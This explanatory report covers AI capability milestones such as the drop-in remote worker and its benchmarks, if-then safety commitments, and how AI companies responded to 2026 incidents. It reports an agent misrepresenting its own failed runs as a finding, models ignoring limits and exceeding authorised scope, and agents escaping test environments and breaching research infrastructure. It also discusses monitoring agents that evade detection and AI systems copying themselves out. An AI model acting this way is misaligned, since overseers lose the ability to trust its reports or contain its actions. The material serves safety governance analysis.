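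If researchers wait five months to see whether an effect lasts, the recognition delay in the earlier example grows from four months to nine, so the trigger has to fire 21 months before the danger instead of 16. They could avoid most of that wait by acting on the immediate effect and assuming that a fixed share of it will last. In the follow-up survey, that share was about 14 percent for AI, but that figure came from single conversations, and the share might be much higher for people who talk to the same system every day.

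## The drop-in remote worker as a milestone

A test of hacking or persuasion measures one skill, but an employer needs someone who can combine many. Some people therefore want the milestone to be the point when a firm can hire an AI system for a computer-based job as it would hire a person.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the term "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought chatbots were less useful than their intelligence would allow because, unlike employees, they couldn't absorb the background that a new hire picks up in the first weeks, work on a problem for a long time, or operate a computer as a person does. He expected chatbots to become something like remote colleagues if developers fixed these problems while models kept improving. He gave no probabilities, but according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thought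 people should take the possibility of AGI by 2027 "extremely seriously".

### What would count

In a workable test, a firm might give an AI system an employee's account, the software and files its colleagues use, and a manager who assigns work in ordinary messages. The system would pass if it did the job for several weeks to the standard the firm expects of a person, without the firm building special software for it or reorganising the work around it.

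The date of the milestone depends on how many jobs have to pass:

- *One job.* AI abilities are uneven, so some job will suit AI long before the others do. This version comes earliest and is the easiest to game, since a firm could pick a post that consists of sorting emails. Anyone using it would have to name the job in advance.
- *Most remote jobs.* This resembles OpenAI's definition of AGI without the physical work. People would have to agree whether to count jobs, workers or wages.
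- *All remote jobs.* AI gets here only when it can do the last and most awkward job. This is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation and has a median date of 2050 among experts, so it has the same problem of coming late.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which it defines as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. The newsletter notes that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

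### Real freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the RLI in *Remote Labor Index* to measure how much remote work AI can automate, using projects that somebody paid for. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few long ones raise the average to about 29 hours and $630. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

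When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, the highest score on the leaderboard. The best score grew about sixfold in roughly eight months, a rate of one doubling every three months. The leaderboard has no results for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best score today is probably higher.

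Some of the rise came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Agents now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises their drafts. The spending limit rose from an initial $30 per project to $150 for Fable 5, three-quarters of what the median client paid a human.

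Anyone using the index as a trigger would have to keep paying human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the model to notice this, and current agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

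The length of a task doesn't predict whether AI can do it. Models fail at some tasks that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, and complete some that take a person hours. Tracking the longest task AI can complete, as METR does, therefore gives little idea of when AI will be able to do most remote jobs.

The index also leaves out much of what turns a series of projects into a job. It excludes work that involves direct contact with clients and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. The agent gets one fixed brief, and no client asks for revisions.

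### Work products graded by experts

AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts compare the AI's product with a professional's without knowing which is which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, OpenAI's models went from winning about 10 percent of these comparisons to about 35 percent in the year before the test came out. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74 percent.

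At that time the best score on the RLI was about 4 percent. GDPval tasks take a person about seven hours and mostly end in a document or spreadsheet, whereas RLI projects often need video or 3D models. GDPval tasks also come with complete instructions. Transformer noted that models did worse in occupations where people build relationships over time or have to work out what a client wants. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a near-perfect score on such tests would mean people delegating more tasks to AI, without AI taking over whole jobs.

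OpenAI has since built GDPval v2 for longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. But the test is internal, so outsiders can't check the result.

### Tests that look more like a job

Scores fall sharply when a model has to find the relevant information itself. AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on projects that would take several weeks, with the facts scattered across thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5, the best model tested, met every requirement on only 3 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On Agents' Last Exam, a Berkeley test covering 55 occupations, The College Fix reports that every model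 in the original study scored zero on the hardest tier.

Epoch AI has tested leading models on its staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two newest, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

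Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as AI reaches the required standard on each. If they are right, AI could take over a job one task at a time, and there might be no particular day on which it became able to do the whole job.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks, and the ratings showed broad, continuous improvement with little sign of sudden jumps. The study included only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so it doesn't show how AI would manage an entire job.

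Weeks of work also require learning on the job, which most of these tests don't measure. An employer probably wouldn't keep a person who made the same mistake in the sixth week as in the first. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that results from a test using a complex board game suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience.

### What has happened in workplaces

Surveys often measure how many people use AI, which doesn't show whether firms have filled jobs with it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI had reached close to 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that companies using AI tend to automate routine tasks and roles they once gave to entry-level staff. AI can also create extra work. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work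 tasks, study finds*, describes a survey of 1,150 American workers, 40 percent of whom had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month that they or a colleague had to redo.

Upwork gives more direct evidence, because clients there can stop buying a service without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers through more than two million contracts between 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to AI. Qualifications, work history and ratings became less predictive of who got hired, and price became more predictive. For nearly all of that period, the best agents could complete hardly any projects alone, so workers can lose income long before a drop-in replacement exists.

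AI has also created demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Upwork has also run agents on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* argues that the cost of getting the agents to finish is more informative than the number of jobs they finished. A firm saves less from a drop-in worker if an expert has to check all of its work.

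### Before or after automated AI research

Aschenbrenner treated the drop-in worker as a step towards automated AI research, since AI that can do any remote job can do an AI researcher's. But an AI company only needs AI to do its own kind of work, and it can make that work much easier to automate by building tools around a model, having its engineers change their habits to suit it, and accepting costs or failure rates that would deter a law firm. Such a system would not pass the test above, which allows no special integration, but it would still speed up research.

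The evidence from late 2026 fits this order. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a report published on a small Russian-language technology site, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first public model that OpenAI has rated High for AI self-improvement. The model did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee. Much of Epoch's work involves code and data, so an ordinary firm might have found the model even less suitable.

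If the drop-in worker did come first, it might not give much warning. Zvi wrote in *The Leopold Model* that Aschenbrenner's timeline after drop-in workers arrive seemed "strangely slow".

### Whether it will happen at all

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever be a drop-in replacement for workers. They expect firms to redesign products and jobs around AI, as firms did with earlier technologies, and people to spend more time supervising it. In that case, AI could transform office work without ever reaching a milestone based on hiring.

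The usual reply is that better agents need less integration. An early agent could use a firm's customer database only if a programmer connected the two, but an agent that can read a screen and use a mouse can work with the same software as everyone else. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model can update customer records, fill in online forms and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises the AI company xAI, told Jones that people working with AI would outperform either alone, but that AI alone would eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess.

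This reply is convincing about software but less so about the other things a new employee has to learn, such as what the manager wants. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user asked for. Human hires need onboarding too, so the milestone only requires that AI need no more of it than they do. A firm could measure this by comparing the hours its staff spend training and correcting AI with the hours they spend on new hires.

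### Which dangers it would warn about

The drop-in remote worker is a good signal of job loss, because firms have a reason to use AI for a job when it is cheaper than hiring a person. Freelancers already have an earlier signal in the falling demand for their work on Upwork.

The drop-in remote worker is also a good signal that economic power is becoming concentrated. Workers have bargaining power because firms and governments need their labour. If a few AI companies could rent out replacements for most remote workers, much of the income from office work would go to those companies and the owners of the chips.

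Another danger is having many drop-in workers inside institutions. Each would have an account, permissions and access to confidential files, and copies of one model would share its faults, so the same flaw could appear in many banks and ministries at once. This resembles Kokotajlo's scenario in which AI spreads through the economy until too many people profit from it for anyone to slow down.

The drop-in remote worker is a weak signal of a sudden acceleration in AI progress, because AI companies can speed up their own research before other firms can use AI as remote workers. It is also a weak signal of cyber attacks, because attackers need much less reliability than employers. An agent that succeeds one time in six is useless as an employee, but an attacker who can run it ten times has about an 84 percent chance of at least one success (1 − (5/6)^10 ≈ 0.84), if the attempts are independent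 and nobody stops the attacker.

Governments could use the milestone to trigger changes to unemployment insurance, retraining and the taxation of AI companies' profits. These changes are slow, so the trigger would have to be an early score rather than the arrival of the drop-in remote worker. Suppose the changes must be ready when AI can complete half of the RLI's projects, and recognition and response take 16 months, as in the earlier example. If the best score doubles every three months, it grows about 40-fold in that time, so the trigger should have been about 1.2 percent, which is below the first published score. If it doubles every six months, the trigger should be about 8 percent, which Opus 4.8 has already passed.

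Institutions can respond faster, and the one-job version of the milestone comes early enough for much of what they need to do. Before giving an AI system an employee's account, a firm could limit its permissions, record its actions and make a named person responsible for it. Safety researchers could move from testing single models to monitoring large numbers of agents at work. Regulators could require banks and public agencies to keep enough trained people to do the work without AI, and test this by having them switch off the agents for a day.

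## Whether crossing a threshold changes what anyone does

Anthropic took up to four months to acknowledge that it had met its acceleration threshold. Recognising sooner that a threshold has been crossed helps only if somebody then acts on it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did respond to warnings, once within a day, but incidents prompted more of their responses than thresholds did.

### Tripwires

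The *tripwire* is the "if" in an if-then commitment, a capability dangerous enough to justify strong and possibly costly safeguards. Karnofsky's six candidates are AI that could:

- guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon;
- give a moderately resourced state's weapons programme the abilities of a team of top experts;
- raise such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services;
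- greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws;
- make professional persuasion far cheaper for the effect it has;
- do all the work of a top company's AI research teams at a similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress in some other way.

To make the list, a capability needs a plausible route to very large harm. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, after allowing for society's reaction. AI-assisted fraud might fail this test because banks would improve their fraud detection after the first incidents. The safeguards also have to be difficult, because a company can adopt an easy one as soon as the danger looks plausible, without any tripwire.

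Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest test that is practical to run. For the first tripwire, an amateur might use the model's help to attempt a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. If the amateur succeeded, the model might still be useless in a real attack, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model is dangerous and put the costly safeguards in place. A company that agrees to this rule before testing has less to argue about when the result is ambiguous.

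### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made a strict commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. It said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said that a pause by one developer while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace.

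Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own duties include a safety roadmap and risk reports with outside review, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The July version, in force when the company met its acceleration threshold, kept this structure. Meeting the threshold therefore committed Anthropic to stronger safeguards, but the company had already withdrawn its general promise to stop if those safeguards were not ready.

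Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, argued for the change. By Zvi's account, he now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

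Anthropic's reason is serious, because a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But Karnofsky had described a narrower solution in 2024, an "escape clause" that would let a company stop complying if a developer without similar commitments was close to building more capable models. Outsiders could more easily check whether that exception applied than whether a company had fallen short of an aspiration.

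Anthropic still postponed a major training run nine months after dropping the pledge. But without the pledge, the public couldn't predict the delay, and would have had no written promise to point to if it hadn't happened. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company can't rewrite a law by itself, which is a good argument for putting the most important commitments into law.

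### What companies did in 2026

The table lists the main responses at the two companies.

| Date (2026) | Response | What set it off | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model | Incidents | Limited access restored by 20 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused some training for two weeks | Incident | Seven or eight weeks after an earlier warning sign |
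| 7 August | OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure environments | Threshold | The day after OpenAI reached its conclusion |
| Late summer | Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 engineers | Incidents | Pause lasted several weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incidents | Days after the latest incident |
| 16 November | OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors | Public pressure | 65 days after a public pledge |
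| End of November | Anthropic postponed pre-training and assigned over 100 more people to safety projects | Leadership's judgement | Under three weeks after it said it had met its threshold |

The first response followed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to keep working on hard problems for a long time, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI took the model offline, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring each task from start to finish. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi praised the pause but argued that a developer who keeps patching individual failures without fixing the underlying problem is "sitting on a time bomb".

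The Hugging Face break-in led to a larger response. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the isolated software environments for training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. But in late May, OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment and had let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The warning came early enough, but OpenAI had no rule that required anyone to stop the evaluation.

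The one clear response to a capability threshold was also the fastest. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so staff did not have to decide whether to act. The break-in probably helped too, because OpenAI had just spent weeks building more secure environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

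The restriction mainly shifted OpenAI's computing power to other models rather than reducing the total. OpenAI's analysis covered computing used for reinforcement learning. In the following week, the amount used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while use by other models rose by 17.2 percent and offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2 percent. The threshold made research on the most dangerous model safer but did little to slow AI research overall.

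Staff time also moved towards safety. OpenAI reports that documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September, the largest absolute increase in any of its major research areas. That averages about 7 percent a month (1.77^(1/8) ≈ 1.07). Some of the growth came from new hires and some from researchers who switched from other work. Growth sped up significantly after the response to the July incident, although OpenAI had been treating new models as High risk for hacking since February. The break-in seems to have shifted more people to safety work than the rating did. The figure measures effort, not results, and better record-keeping could account for part of the rise.

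Public pressure produced the slowest response in the table. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, has a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

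Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was responding to a failed safety test, not to a capability threshold or an accident. This is closer to how a trigger should work, since OpenAI acted before the public could use the model.

### What has to be ready beforehand

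A company can respond within a day only if it has made most of the preparations beforehand. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should have ready before AI takes over much of their research. Its recommendations came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government.

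A company should have two measures in place by the time AI automates most of its research and engineering. It reaches that point when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. First, staff should understand how the company trains its models and checks that they are safe, even if AI does most of that work. Second, the company should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs, even if they try to evade detection.

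The other two measures are due before AI can improve itself to catastrophic levels within about a year, with relatively little computing power and help from only a handful of people. "Catastrophic" here means able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. By this point, companies should quickly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. Their security should also keep well-funded attackers from stealing their AI software and AI systems from copying themselves out. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never reach this second point.

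The first point may be close. OpenAI's research staff typically valued their coding agents at 40 percent of their team's headcount, and the test requires more than 50 percent. The comparison is rough because they answered for their teams and the test covers a whole company.

Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" because most of the safeguards take over two years to prepare. A developer that began when the paper came out would still be preparing at the end of 2026. But they think developers can anticipate research automation by tracking how much code AI writes and how long a task it can handle, and can strengthen their controls gradually as these figures rise.

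Some safety work can't be done until AI is capable enough to help, so AI companies plan to put AI to work on safety during the short period when it is speeding up research. Cotra pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that staff will become the bottleneck if they check everything the AI produces, but may give it the power to take over if they don't. A company therefore needs reliable ways to decide which of the AI's work to trust before that period begins.

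A company also has to notice that the window has opened. Cotra mentions a METR trial in which software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. She did not expect this to last, and by November 2026 METR had found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. A company that ran such a trial only once, early on, would have concluded that the window was still closed.

Suppose the window lasts 12 months and a company takes four months to recognise it. If the amount of AI labour stayed constant, the company would lose a third of it. If it doubled every three months, the first four months would account for only about a tenth of the year's total:

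(2^(4/3) − 1) / (2^4 − 1) ≈ 0.10

A late start might then waste little AI labour, but it would waste a third of the time people have for checking the work, and that time does not double every three months. AI might also become good at improving benchmark scores before it becomes good at safety research, since scores are easier to reward in training. Companies would then have to redirect AI labour towards work it was worse at, while their competitors used their own to move ahead.

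### Acting on an uncertain signal

People who wait for proof will usually be late, so they need a rule for acting on a probability. The simplest rule is to act when:

probability of the danger × loss avoided > cost of acting

Karnofsky applies the same principle to tripwires. Safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. If a $5 billion response would prevent $80 billion of damage, it is worth the money when the danger is more than 6.25 percent likely (5/80).

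This shows whether acting is better than never acting, but it might be better still to wait for more evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger has a 10 percent chance of arriving. Decision-makers could start their response immediately, which would prevent $80 billion of damage if the danger was real. They could also wait for one of two signals:

- *An early, noisy signal.* It leaves enough time to prevent the full $80 billion. It appears in 80 percent of cases where the danger is coming, but also in 30 percent of cases where it isn't.
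- *A late, certain signal.* It appears only when the danger is coming, and always does, but by then a response can prevent only $30 billion of damage.

The early signal appears 35 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35). When it does, the danger is real in only 23 percent of cases (0.08 / 0.35).

The expected benefit of each policy, after subtracting the cost *C* of the response in billions of dollars, is:

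- start now: 0.10 × 80 − *C*
- wait for the early signal: 0.08 × 80 − 0.35*C*
- wait for the late signal: 0.10 × 30 − 0.10*C*

| Cost of the response | Start now | Early, noisy signal | Late, certain signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 7.0 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| $5 billion | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| $20 billion | −12.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, acting without waiting for a signal is best if the response costs less than about $2.5 billion. Between that and about $13.6 billion, which includes the $5 billion response, it is best to act on the noisy signal, even though most of its alarms are false. Above $13.6 billion, it is best to wait for the late signal, because false alarms would cost more than acting early would save.

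The results depend on the guesses. If the late response could prevent nothing, waiting for certainty would be pointless regardless of cost. If the possible loss is human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify spending almost any amount, which some people take as a reason to distrust the rule. The example also leaves out the harm from false alarms, which may lead people to stop believing the signal.

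Suppose a company counts only its own losses and would bear 5 percent of the $80 billion. When the noisy signal appears, acting would save it about $0.9 billion on average (0.23 × 0.05 × 80) but cost it $5 billion. By the same rule, the company would ignore an alarm that society as a whole should act on. The risk of a competitor overtaking it would be another reason not to act.

### A layered scheme

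The best signal depends on how burdensome the response is, so people can use different signals for different purposes. Measures that impose little burden, such as limiting what agents can reach on the internet, need no trigger. For other measures, people can start preparing based on forecasts, act when a risk-linked threshold is crossed, and conduct a review when a general milestone is reached.

*Forecasts.* Karnofsky suggests that a company can decide how many people to assign to safeguards based on how many years away it expects a tripwire capability to be. If preparation takes two years and recognizing the danger takes four months, the company should start preparing when it forecasts the danger to be 28 months away. For the automated coder, Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast of mid-2028 means starting around February or March 2026. Lifland's forecast of mid-2030 means starting two years later.

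Each risk-linked threshold needs a written response, a deadline and a named person who has to act. Incidents should also count as thresholds, because capability thresholds cover neither the long-running OpenAI model that ignored limits nor the escapes in May. For example, a company could agree in advance to stop any evaluation in which a model leaves its test environment.

When AI meets a general milestone, people can ask what their list of dangers has missed and whether their earlier assumptions still hold. This review might lead to new thresholds, but nobody should wait for it before acting on the old ones.

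Forecasts can change faster than anyone can prepare. Before April 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast was late 2029, which meant starting preparations in the second half of 2027. After his update, the new starting date had already passed. A company could reduce this problem by starting when the more pessimistic of several forecasts falls within the time it needs to prepare, though it would also make more false starts.

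Companies could also use a direct measurement as a trigger, but it may miss important progress. OpenAI has proposed that developers share their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, taken after pre-training and before later training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is useful but notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. A trigger based on perplexity would have given hardly any warning in those years. Models also divide text into units differently, which makes it hard to compare companies' scores.

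People may stop treating a threshold as serious once AI reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the commitments a cautious person would have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Since AI has now done these things, or nearly done them, the essay argues that companies should pause. A fair reply is that the 2020 author would not have known how limited the early cases would be, and that researchers learned a lot by studying them. But people could make the same reply each time AI crosses a threshold, so the written response to a threshold should specify what evidence would justify not acting.

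Competition can undermine every layer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He wrote this three days after OpenAI released Astra. Each company would give up less under a scheme that binds several at once, because none would fall behind the others by following it.

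Some harms also have no threshold. Karnofsky says if-then commitments suit a small number of separate catastrophes better than risks that build up through many smaller incidents. If people lose influence over AI gradually, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of weak systems spreading through the economy, no single event would trigger action, and the general review might come after they had lost most of it. Governments could instead review at fixed dates how much work and decision-making they have handed to AI, and how quickly they could take it back.
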